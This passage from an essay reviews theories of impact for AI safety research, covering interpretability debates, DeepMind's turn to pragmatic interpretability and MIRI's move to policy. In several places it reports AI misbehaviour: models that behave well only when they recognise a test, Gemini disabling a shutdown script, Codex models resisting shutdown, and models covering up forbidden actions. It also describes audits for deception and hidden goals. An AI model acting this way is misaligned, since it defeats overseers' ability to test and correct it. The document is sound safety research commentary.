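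A reason for doing interpretability research can be true even if people thought of it after they had entered the field. Three years after Nanda's list, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals to help audit the model before release. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the model had stopped misbehaving in Anthropic's existing alignment tests but had also become much better at recognising them as tests. When researchers suppressed the internal signal for this recognition, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The intervention itself could have caused some of the misbehaviour, although the DeepMind team doubts it. The audit was close to the use Nanda had proposed in his entries on auditing.

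The timing matters for a different reason. If someone would have found arguments for a line of research whether or not it was valuable, the existence of those arguments is very weak evidence of its value. A researcher can test this by spending the same three hours on a list for a rival agenda. If that list is equally long and plausible, the first one is no reason to prefer interpretability.

Whether a reason rules anything out is a better sign than timing. "Speeds up other alignment research" excludes almost nothing an interpretability researcher might want to do, which may be part of its appeal. Auditing for deception rules out more, because someone with that aim should choose projects that bear on deception. One well-known study traced how GPT-2, a language model from 2019, selects which of two names should complete a sentence. Segerie cannot see how this helps to detect deception. The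 researchers could reasonably reply that they were developing methods on an easy case. The theory then also assumes that the methods will carry over to harder cases, which somebody should check.

A reason was guiding the work if the researcher drops or changes the project when that reason fails. A list of nineteen makes it very easy to move on to another reason and carry on exactly as before, in which case the failed reason had no real effect on the work. Much the same test applies when a simpler method turns out to provide the benefit, which is why *Impact stories for model internals*, a 2023 workshop exercise inspired by Nanda's list, has researchers ask whether the benefit requires looking inside the model at all.

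### What nineteen reasons add up to

In LessWrong's later review of its 2022 posts, Nanda still stood by the list's main point, that interpretability could help in many ways. Nanda was undecided about whether researchers should think about theories of impact day to day or simply try to do good science. Either way, Nanda thought it better to have several reasons in mind than to work backwards from a single fragile theory of impact.

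Whether several reasons are much safer than one depends on how they are related. Suppose that each of the nineteen has only a 5 percent chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that at least one holds is

1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.62

so a collection of long shots becomes a better than even bet.

Now suppose that all nineteen depend on one shared premise, such as that people can understand frontier models well enough to build reliable tools. Give this premise a probability of 0.2, and give each reason a probability of 0.25 if the premise is true. Each reason still has a 5 percent chance overall, because 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. But the chance that at least one holds is now

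0.2 × (1 − 0.75¹⁹) ≈ 0.20

| Number of reasons, each at 5% | At least one holds, if independent | At least one holds, with a shared premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 15% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 19 | 62% | 20% |
| 38 | 86% | 20% |

With a shared premise, the first five reasons account for most of the total probability, and adding more cannot raise it above 20 percent. Raising the probability of each of the nineteen reasons from 0.25 to 0.35 adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, whereas raising the premise's probability from 0.2 to 0.3 brings the total to about 30 percent. Someone with a long list should therefore spend less time extending it and more time finding out whether the premise is true.

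The correlation matters less to someone who wants the largest total benefit, because the expected number of reasons that hold is 19 × 0.05, or 0.95, whether or not they share a premise. If they do share one, there is a four in five chance that none holds, and otherwise nearly five hold on average. A funder with many other projects might accept that gamble, but a company relying on interpretability as a safeguard should not.

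Nanda's reasons fall somewhere between these two cases. Most need tools that work on frontier models, and three are versions of auditing. But the sixteenth reason, making people's ignorance obvious, could hold even if the research largely failed.

Commenting on Segerie's article in 2023, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that mechanistic interpretability probably has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful. For almost any randomly chosen part of a model, researchers would need to account for about 90 percent of what training had achieved there. By this standard, an explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would need at least 100 million words. A well-known study of how an image model detects curves had explained about half of the loss, the usual measure of a model's errors. Greenblatt estimated that this was probably well under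 10 percent by the stricter measure. If Greenblatt is right, most of the nineteen reasons for pursuing mechanistic interpretability depend on this same level of success. Greenblatt was more hopeful about methods that start from a model's high-level behaviour, which could be useful without such a complete explanation.

### Segerie's critique

Segerie's article began as a reply to Nanda's list, and its appendix works through the reasons one by one. Segerie deliberately leaned towards overstatement so that readers would dispute specific points. The article's main claim is that other methods could probably achieve the goals of interpretability better. People could encourage developers to cooperate by working on governance, and could find a model's weaknesses simply by talking to it. On predicting future systems, Segerie argued that interpretability had mostly explained surprises after the fact.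 For example, researchers first observed grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after memorising its training data, and only then looked inside the network to find out why.

Segerie thought that auditing for deception was out of reach. Hubinger had described eight levels of progress in interpretability, of which only the top two would help against a deceptive model, and Segerie put the field at level two. There might also be no deceptive thought to find. A model could behave well because that is a good strategy while people are in charge, without ever having planned what it would do if they were not. Even a complete inventory of a model's features, the concepts it represents internally, would not show whether the model is dangerous, since a feature that responds to guns could belong to a dangerous model or to one that is good at spotting guns.

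The critique also covers possible harms, which Nanda's list leaves out. Better understanding might speed up AI progress or give companies false confidence, and Segerie argued that a theory of impact should explain why the benefits are larger. Christopher Potts later answered sceptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) with cases in which interpretability had improved AI systems. For example, a method from 2013 led to a state-of-the-art image classifier, and a discovery about language models led to better designs for a different type of network. These cases show that interpretability research can be useful, but they are also examples of the faster progress that worried Segerie, so they don't settle whether the research makes AI safer.

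Segerie also worried that interpretability was drawing people away from other safety work. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects at the end of ARENA, an AI safety training programme, were on interpretability. Segerie wanted more people to work on policy, public outreach and benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. One commenter on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* objected that Segerie had only asserted the value of these alternatives. The objection is fair, because Segerie examined Nanda's reasons much more closely than the case for the alternatives.

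Segerie also asked Google DeepMind and OpenAI for a written plan of what they expected their interpretability research to achieve. Shah replied in a personal capacity that it was mainly a bet on new "affordances", meaning things researchers cannot do now but will be able to do. For example, in debate, a tool that showed which topics a model was thinking about would let the model's opponent challenge its hidden reasoning as well as its stated arguments. Shah did not try to work backwards from such uses to current projects in any detail, because it is hard to predict what several more years of research will make possible.

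The bet still influenced which projects Shah favoured. Shah had become less keen on tracing by hand how models carry out small algorithmic tasks, since this relied on well-tested techniques and did little to extend them. Shah was keener on applying tools to practical problems, where researchers who misunderstand the model will fail. Shah also thought that some of Segerie's objections were too broad. The objections that interpretability could speed up AI progress, and that a model might learn to fool it, would in Shah's view count against almost any technique for building aligned models.

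Segerie later graded the article's claims, using symbols for ranges of probability. Segerie was more than 90 percent confident that interpretability had still not reliably predicted future systems. Segerie thought "out of reach" had become slightly too strong for auditing deception, although the first major evidence of deception had come from behavioural tests. The fear that useful results would be too dangerous to publish now looked basically wrong to Segerie. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into more interpretable features, had also worked better than Segerie expected. Few of Nanda's nineteen reasons are specific enough to grade this way.

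It is less clear that the critique changed anyone's plans. Segerie had already stopped treating interpretability as a priority when the article appeared, and later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who was considering interpretability work, read the article to see if it would talk him out of the idea, and it mostly didn't. He took much of it to mean that existing work was unimpressive, and thought the obvious response was to do better work. ARENA and two other training programmes broadened their courses, as Segerie had wanted, but there is no evidence that the article was the cause.

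### Whether basic research needs a theory of impact

In a 2023 comment on Segerie's article, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, called the whole exercise the wrong type of reasoning for novel science. Ngo argued that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought that was enough to recommend it. Ngo agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it, but thought people in alignment spent too much effort reasoning backwards from the outcomes they wanted and too little looking for questions on which they could get useful feedback now. Ngo added that most machine learning researchers had the opposite fault.

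Ngo returned to the subject in December 2025, after Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had turned away from complete reverse-engineering and begun advising researchers to start from a goal. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Ngo argued that thinking about theories of change, comparative advantage and payoffs within ten years itself steers people away from important discoveries. Ngo said that these discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that it is almost impossible to identify a theory of change for the greatest of them in advance. Ngo asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and then trying to do so before they had worked out the theory. Ngo also asked them to imagine the sense of scarcity the two would feel if they considered only plans they expected to work within a decade.

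The rest of the comment was about AI safety more broadly. Ngo thought a generation of researchers had settled for marginal improvements, such as capability evaluations, forecasting, frightening demonstrations and safety cases. Ngo also thought that large parts of the field were not even trying to do something that could solve misalignment, and that most of it seemed to be aiming to produce a persuasive memo for politicians.

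Shah answered that the vast majority of progress comes from marginal approaches, so anyone who thinks such approaches can succeed should generally favor them. He argued that monitoring a model's written reasoning, or AI control, could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of this beforehand. Ngo then dropped the word "marginalist" as confusing and narrowed the claim. He said that engineering might reduce the risk, but that people would be relying partly on luck and it could also do harm. Only research that aims at something principled seemed robustly good to him, and he counted mechanistic interpretability as one of about two examples in the field. Shah agreed that engineering could backfire but still expected it to reduce risk substantially on average. By the end they were arguing mostly about how far to trust partial measures, and hardly at all about the value of science.

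Another commenter objected to Ngo that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI, and so had helped to create the danger. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, but that with deep learning the field had set this aim aside in favour of measurable performance.

Newton and Darwin are a poor sample of curiosity-driven research because people remember the projects that succeeded. An estimate of how often such research proves useful would also have to include the projects that led nowhere. Basic discoveries can also come from practical aims. Louis Pasteur's work on fermentation, for example, began partly with the troubles of a distiller in Lille. Newton also had no deadline, whereas many alignment researchers expect dangerous systems within years, and a discovery that proves useful in fifty years would be too late for them. Ngo still makes a good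 argument against requiring a complete chain of steps before any research can begin.

Nanda's team accepts part of it. They agree that undirected exploration may produce the most important insights, but disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. Their advice is for the next person deciding what to work on. Because interpretability attracts people who enjoy open-ended science, they expect the field already does too much exploration relative to its value. They suggest exploring freely for a set period, often about two weeks, and then deliberately deciding whether to continue.

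In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025), a researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal that Nanda's team gave up. Gao wants to understand neural networks fully but admits that this may be impossible. Gao's theory of impact is that understanding would help people choose between explanations that look the same from outside, such as whether a model is scheming or merely behaving well. It would also be more likely than a quick fix to keep working on future systems that differ from today's.

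Gao's plan doesn't set out detailed steps from the research to a safer world, but it does include a way to measure progress. Researchers identify the parts of a network that they think produce a behaviour, disable everything else, and check whether the behaviour remains. This test lets them follow their curiosity and still say in advance what would count as failure. A well-known 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but only in models that the team trained to be easier to interpret.

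Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures that Gao's team can devise. One commenter doubted that full understanding was possible even in principle. To answer even one question about a model with certainty, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network made the answer wrong, and no one can keep that much detail in mind.

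## Two teams that changed direction: Google DeepMind's interpretability group and MIRI

Two AI alignment teams have publicly explained why they abandoned a line of work, which research teams rarely do. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit and one of the first organisations to work on AI alignment, lost hope in its main research programme in 2020 and was prioritising policy and communication by 2024.

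People in both organisations had written down theories of impact years before they changed course. Disappointing results seem to have influenced them more than the documents did, although at DeepMind, asking what the research was for led to the tests that produced those results.

### How DeepMind's team now chooses projects

A focused project starts with a theory of impact. Suppose researchers want to be able to check how well aligned future models are. A model that recognises tests and behaves well only while they last would defeat such checks, so the researchers adopt the narrower goal of stopping models from acting differently when tested. The team calls this kind of intermediate goal a North Star. The researchers then choose a proxy task. They find a current model that behaves well because it has recognised a test, and they try to suppress the effect.

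The team judges a proxy task by asking whether success would convince the researchers that they were closer to the North Star. It acknowledges weaknesses in three of its examples.

| Theory of impact | North Star | Proxy task | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check how aligned future models are | Stop models acting differently when tested | Suppress test-aware behaviour in a current model | The intervention may cause misbehaviour of its own |
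| Catch an AI system that schemes against people | Identify its hidden goals | Plant a goal in a model and ask researchers who don't know it to find it | The researchers had data that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so a clever search could succeed |
| Catch an AI system that schemes against people | Detect deception | Spot lies in natural settings, such as a model's answers about tests it has faked | It is hard to establish that a false answer is deliberate |

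Researchers then try the least resource-intensive methods first, even if these don't involve studying the model's internals. In one case, the team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it had finished them. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Tools for studying the internals of such a large model take a lot of resources, so the team began by reading its written reasoning, which suggested that Gemini was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied, and they ended the investigation. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation does not cover every model.

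Exploratory projects reverse the order. The researchers start in a setting that looks important under several theories of impact, such as real cases of deception by deployed models, and follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks. Every few days they stop to ask what the main idea is. At the end, ideally with someone from outside the project, they look for a proxy task that their idea helps with. If they can't find one, they should try something else. They may extend the period once, by a fixed amount.

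In a project the team supervised, two researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The largest differences were at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. This suggested that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. They built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers chose this proxy task after they had the idea, but the experiment was new and could have failed, so it is much better evidence than fitting a theory to existing results would have been.

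In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post appeared, Nanda described how the team chooses projects as a series of filters. The team starts with everything that might help advanced AI go well. It keeps what it considers critical, then what suits interpretability researchers, and finally what it can study on today's models. One informal comparison supports starting from a goal. When the team read through records of Gemini 3 Pro's training, it found some strange behaviour, including apparent frustration ("My trust in reality is fading"), but it judged the work much less productive before it had a North Star in mind.

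### What the team learned from sparse autoencoders

The procedure is largely a response to how the team spent 2024, when it worked mostly on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If *x* is the list of numbers that makes up the model's activity at some point, the autoencoder produces an approximate copy:

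x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activity that represents one feature, and each *f* is that feature's strength, which is zero for nearly all features. Using fewer features makes the copy easier to read but less accurate.

Researchers often score the copy by substituting it for the original activity and measuring how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. For example, suppose the model's error is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 if researchers delete the activity, and is 2.4 if they substitute the copy. The copy then recovers (10.0 − 2.4) / (10.0 − 2.0), or 95 percent, of the performance lost through deletion. A better design might recover 97 percent with the same number of features.

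The team found better designs by such measures and showed that the method still worked on frontier models. But it could not say what an improved score meant. A perfect copy would have been excellent, but nobody expected one or knew how small the error had to be for any particular use. *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic paper from late 2023, had made the method popular. The team now says that in the six months after that paper, it learned little about whether sparse autoencoders could make a model's activity readable in general.

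According to Nanda, progress came when the team stopped asking whether it was on track for a complete decomposition and started asking what it could do with the technique. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better. It tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and published the results in March 2025. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activity, were nearly perfect even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Classifiers that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Results were also poor on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

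Sparse autoencoders did better when researchers did not know what they were looking for. They helped reveal that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and they helped researchers extract a model's hidden goal. The team concluded that the technique was useful but didn't justify the effort the field was putting into it, so it gave the work lower priority without stopping entirely. Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of interpretability tools for outside researchers that includes sparse autoencoders, less than three weeks after the team announced its new approach.

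The team therefore changed its priorities because the readable features did not beat linear probes on unfamiliar prompts. If they had, the team would have had a good reason to continue. No reconstruction score could have given it as clear a reason to stop as this comparison did.

### The evaluation-awareness example

The team's main illustration of its approach is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing the model's awareness of being tested raised measured misalignment from 0 percent to about 8 percent. To isolate this awareness, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic recorded the model's internal activity on two prompts, one indicating that the model was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. Lindsey's team then subtracted the difference between the two recordings, called a steering vector, from the model's activity as it ran. Sparse autoencoders did no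 better than this method, despite years of work on them.

The result is useful because the original 0 percent was clearly wrong, but 8 percent is not a precise measure of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. The steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, and DeepMind's team regards the alignment tests as highly contrived. Lindsey found several vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone, so a model that doesn't mention tests may still recognise them. Researchers have to choose the vector by how well it suppresses this awareness and only then look at the behaviour, because searching for the vector that produces the most misbehaviour would inflate the measured rate.

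The example is also weak support for starting from a theory of impact. Lindsey's project began with curiosity about what would happen if the model believed it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful as a final check but not during the research, and worries about focusing on them too much. Another of Lindsey's projects started from the question "What is the Assistant?" and ran for a month or two without a clear goal before it found a direction in the model's activity that might make the model harder to manipulate. DeepMind's team thinks Lindsey's group can work this way because, unlike most researchers, it has excellent judgement and is among the first to see inside new frontier models, where there is almost always something to find.

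### Which beliefs the plan depends on

Few research teams ask directly which beliefs their work depends on, but DeepMind's team does. It discusses two premises: that its main priority is for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well, and that its work should pay off within about ten years. The team is uncertain when AGI will arrive but thinks two to five years is likely enough to give special weight to work that would help in that time.

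Neither premise is load-bearing in Dewar's sense. The team says it would follow roughly the same approach if it had other goals, and that frequent feedback would still matter if AGI were 20 years away. The plan depends much more on a belief the team mentions in support of the second premise, that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps and that research with feedback makes faster progress for the same effort. Ngo uses the history of science to object to this belief. The team's best evidence for it is a single case, its own year of work with sparse autoencoders.

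Another important assumption appears only among the replies to objections. The team expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to today's language models. If they turn out very different, success on today's proxy tasks may be weak evidence about them. The team replies, correctly, that almost all empirical safety work would have the same problem, but the plan still depends on the assumption. The list also leaves out the assumption that someone will act on the results, perhaps because the team works inside a company that could use them.

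The team is clearer than most about what would not change its mind. It says the Sonnet 4.5 example is not crucial to its argument, because its views come from many projects. It says the same of its picture of neural networks, in which a few legible structures explain the main features of a model's behaviour and a long tail of messy rules explains the rest.

### Criticism of proxy tasks

The danger is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a benchmark made of such cases but miss real strategic deception. The team recommends that researchers keep looking for ways they could succeed at the task without making progress towards the North Star, and change the task when that happens.

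Amer (2026), in *Balancing rigor and utility*, supports the new approach but considers this remedy inadequate. Researchers need to know when a proxy has stopped tracking its goal, and the team does not explain how they would find out. This gap is serious because the North Star concerns models that don't exist yet, so nobody can check the proxy against them. The best available substitute is probably to hold out some tests that differ from the proxy in known ways. If a lie detector does well on its benchmark but fails on a new kind of lie, researchers have found at least one difference between the proxy and the goal before anyone relies on the detector.

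A commenter on DeepMind's post thought the team had chosen the wrong kind of proxy. The team prefers studying problems that occur naturally in current models to studying models deliberately trained to have a flaw, because artificial cases may have quirks that don't generalise. The commenter argued that future systems will be much more aware of their situation, so an artificial model with that awareness may be a better proxy for them. For example, researchers can sometimes extract a secret by making a model begin its answer with "My secret plan is". This works on models that don't detect the technique, but a more capable model may detect it. Nanda agreed that artificial models are useful for testing a narrow claim, but doubted that open-ended exploration of them would reveal much about real systems. The two positions are fairly close, since a proxy task usually tests a narrow claim.

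A 2026 forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, raises the opposite worry, that proxy tasks will crowd out understanding. Interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but under the new approach, their methods are judged against simpler ones that don't require this work. Projects survive if they improve a number, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. The post's example is the natural language autoencoder, which uses one copy of a language model to describe internal activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. Nobody can trace which part of the activity led to which part of the description, and the first copy may describe thoughts that aren't there.

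These limitations are real, and the tool's developers acknowledge them. But early evidence points against the post's prediction that the tool might fail as a safety measure. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They corroborated their findings with independent methods. AI agents with the tool also did better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. A tool can evidently help an auditor before anyone understands how it works, as long as the auditor checks its output by other means.

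The DeepMind team's answer to the general worry is to set tasks that researchers can complete only by learning something about a model. Examples are finding a goal that someone else has planted in the model and predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. This approach works less well for discoveries whose uses nobody can yet imagine.

### What has happened since

DeepMind's team does not appear to have reversed its decision, and its later research updates fit the new approach. In one, the team reported that Gemini does not always behave better when it can tell it is being tested, contrary to a common assumption about models. In others, it traced many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to supervised fine-tuning, the training stage in which a model imitates example answers, and showed that very simple AI agents can reliably find interesting differences in behaviour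 between two models.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that over the past year the team shifted substantially from trying to fully understand neural networks to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It did so partly because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only a model's text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic also needed to explain why its models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

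The strongest challenge to the change comes from researchers who think full understanding is closer than DeepMind's team believed. Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay by Cammarata published by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread this evidence, including work Cammarata co-wrote. Preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90 percent of these sides had one main job, 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as a single job, and Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis.

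Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in one type of model raised its error by only 2.9 percent, but that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods would work on those companies' unpublished designs.

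DeepMind's team never ruled out that ambitious work could succeed, but it asked researchers to judge such work by results on tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, did this for individual neurons, which they selected in openly available models and used without further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. By the team's own standard, these results are a good reason to keep some people working on neurons, but not yet to return to complete reverse-engineering, since simple trained classifiers still usually do better at detection, as they did against sparse autoencoders.

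### MIRI's theory and the failure of its research

*2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, by Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explains MIRI's reasoning. Soares thought that people were too confused about basic ideas such as alignment and intelligence to build advanced AI safely. MIRI aimed to clear up enough of this confusion, a process Soares called "deconfusion", before the technology could cause a catastrophe. Solving MIRI's mathematical problems would let future developers see the alignment problem clearly, though it would not directly tell them how to build an aligned system. A space programme similarly needs Newtonian mechanics before it can plan a route to the Moon.

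MIRI had started a new programme in 2017 alongside its older mathematical work. Part of it sought an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains today's neural networks. The aim was to find new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent and possible to align from the start. Soares believed good software engineers could speed up this work, whereas MIRI had previously depended on an unusual kind of mathematician. Soares also thought the work was urgent, since many people at MIRI were alarmed by the pace of machine learning. MIRI decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them, partly because it feared some could speed up AI development.

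This is a real theory of impact, and a demanding one, because the understanding must arrive before advanced AI does. The later steps are much less clear. New foundations would make AI safer only if the companies building the most capable systems used them, even though gradient descent already worked well and was improving quickly. MIRI's secrecy made adoption harder still. Soares did not name a result or a date that would lead MIRI to conclude the programme had failed.

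MIRI reached that judgement two years later. In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's chief operating officer, reported limited progress in the research that its leaders had been most excited about. Soares wrote in the same update that the programme had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Part of the reason was that the work was going too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was. MIRI's leaders had no replacement ready and began looking for more promising plans, while some of its other researchers continued their mathematical work.

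### How MIRI moved to policy

For the next two years MIRI's leaders mostly became more pessimistic. On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, in which he argued in earnest that humanity was very unlikely to survive. In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. That October, Bourgon became chief executive and Soares became president.

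Bourgon explained the new direction in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (January 2024). MIRI now thought it very unlikely that alignment research would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. But ChatGPT had made the public and policymakers much more willing to discuss the danger, so meaningful government action looked more likely than before. MIRI's first objective became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and its second was to explain the danger to a wide audience. Research came third and still included some technical alignment work, though Bourgon doubted it would have time to succeed unless governments slowed AI development.

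MIRI changed its staffing and projects to fit its new direction. It built a team to study how an international agreement could work in practice, including how countries might verify compliance. In mid-2024 it parted ways with its remaining researchers on agent foundations, its former speciality, which is the mathematical study of goal-directed systems. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

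The new theory of impact would require major governments, including rivals, to agree to a halt, enforce it and maintain it long enough for researchers to learn to build such systems safely. The 2024 update is clearer than the 2018 one about who would have to act. It also gives outsiders more to check, because they can see whether governments are moving towards an agreement but could not see MIRI's private research.

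### What moved the two teams

Both teams spent years on work they later gave up, despite having written theories of impact. Nanda had published the longlist of reasons for interpretability in 2022, and several of them concerned practical uses such as auditing, but his team still spent the first half of 2024 improving reconstruction scores. The longlist explained why interpretability might be useful, but it included no targets or deadlines for particular techniques.

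The framework from December 2025 cannot have caused the change either, because the team had already lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders that March. By July, when Robert Wiblin interviewed Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda had stopped hoping for complete reverse-engineering. The framework records lessons from a change that was mostly over. Asking a simpler question in mid-2024, about what sparse autoencoders were good for, seems to have helped. This question was about impact, but the team needed experiments to answer it.

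MIRI's written theory may have played a larger part. It required the research to succeed before advanced AI arrived, and Soares and Yudkowsky judged the research by that standard in 2020. But they had believed in such a deadline for years and would surely have applied it without the 2018 document. A written milestone, such as a system the new programme should have produced by the end of 2019, might have brought the decision forward. It would also have let donors and other researchers see what had gone wrong.

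The evidence that test results caused the change of direction is much stronger for DeepMind than for MIRI. DeepMind's team published the comparisons that disappointed it, and anyone can repeat them on open models. MIRI did not publish most of its failed work, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ideas were wrong, the problem was too hard or the team carried out the programme badly. A researcher who wanted to try again would draw a different lesson from each explanation.

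Shorter timelines mattered more at MIRI than at DeepMind. A programme that needs another 20 years is worth continuing if advanced AI is 40 years away but not if it is 10 years away, even if the research is going equally well in both cases. MIRI's leaders judged progress against a deadline, so their account does not show how much of the change was due to slow research and how much to the approaching deadline. At DeepMind, the linear probes would have beaten the sparse autoencoders whatever date the team expected for AGI. Timelines probably had more influence on the team's wider decision to give up on complete reverse-engineering, which might still succeed with enough time.

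The role of leadership is harder to assess. Bourgon became MIRI's chief executive three years after it had lost hope in its research and seven months after Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, so Bourgon did not start the change but may have made it more thorough. DeepMind's team kept the same leader. It thanks Rohin Shah for having been right about many of these points well before the team was, so the experiments may have confirmed what a respected colleague had been arguing for years. The team denies that it was trying to prove its usefulness to Google. It says that it has a lot of autonomy and that people outside AI companies had recommended much the same approach.

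Both teams also changed direction when a better alternative appeared. DeepMind's researchers could study evaluation awareness because models had recently begun to show it clearly. MIRI gave up on its main research programme in 2020 because the research had failed, but it turned to policy only in 2023, when the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

Anthropic's similar shift suggests that circumstances could have produced much of the change at DeepMind even without the framework. Lindsey had been wary of organising research around proxy tasks but still moved towards work that would be useful sooner, in large part because of more capable models and real incidents. The two shifts are not independent, however, because Lindsey commented on a draft of DeepMind's post and the teams follow each other's work closely.

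Nearly all of this evidence comes from the people who made the decisions. Their accounts show what reasons they gave and when. The accounts are more believable where they are embarrassing, as when DeepMind's team admits to significant tactical errors or MIRI tells its supporters that its main programme has failed. But they cannot show what either team would have done without a written theory, and people tend to remember past decisions as more orderly than they were. For instance, DeepMind's team says that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that sparse autoencoders would make it easier to steer a model away from evaluation awareness. A forecast written in 2024 would be much stronger evidence that the later result changed the team's mind.

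These two cases cannot show how often a theory of impact changes a decision. One long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, thanking Nanda for the post, remarked, "Most people pivot quietly." Teams that drop their theory without saying so, or keep working after it has failed, leave no account to examine.

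## Agenda documents that state their conditions: Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a document that explains the company's whole approach to AI safety and what it depends on. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) lists five assumptions behind Google DeepMind's plan and gives evidence for each. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) instead describes three scenarios, in which making advanced AI safe is fairly easy, hard or impossible, and what the company would do in each.

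Both documents mostly describe work that was already under way. Anthropic had trained its first Claude model about a year before it published its views, and Shah and colleagues prioritize research areas that already had some empirical support. The assumptions in these documents are therefore weak evidence of why each company chose its current work.

### Four tests for an assumption

An assumption in a research agenda is most useful if it is specific enough to be wrong, if the agenda states what would show that it is failing and what the researchers would do then, and if someone later checks it. "AI progress will continue" meets none of these conditions. A hypothetical company could instead assume that the computing power used in the largest training runs will at least triple every year until 2030, check the figure each January, and plan to move half its safety staff to other projects if growth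 falls short two years in a row.

The tests matter most for assumptions that are used to justify leaving something out of a plan. A town that skips flood preparations because it assumes the river will stay low can lose much more than it saves on sandbags, so it needs to know what would prove that assumption wrong.

### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

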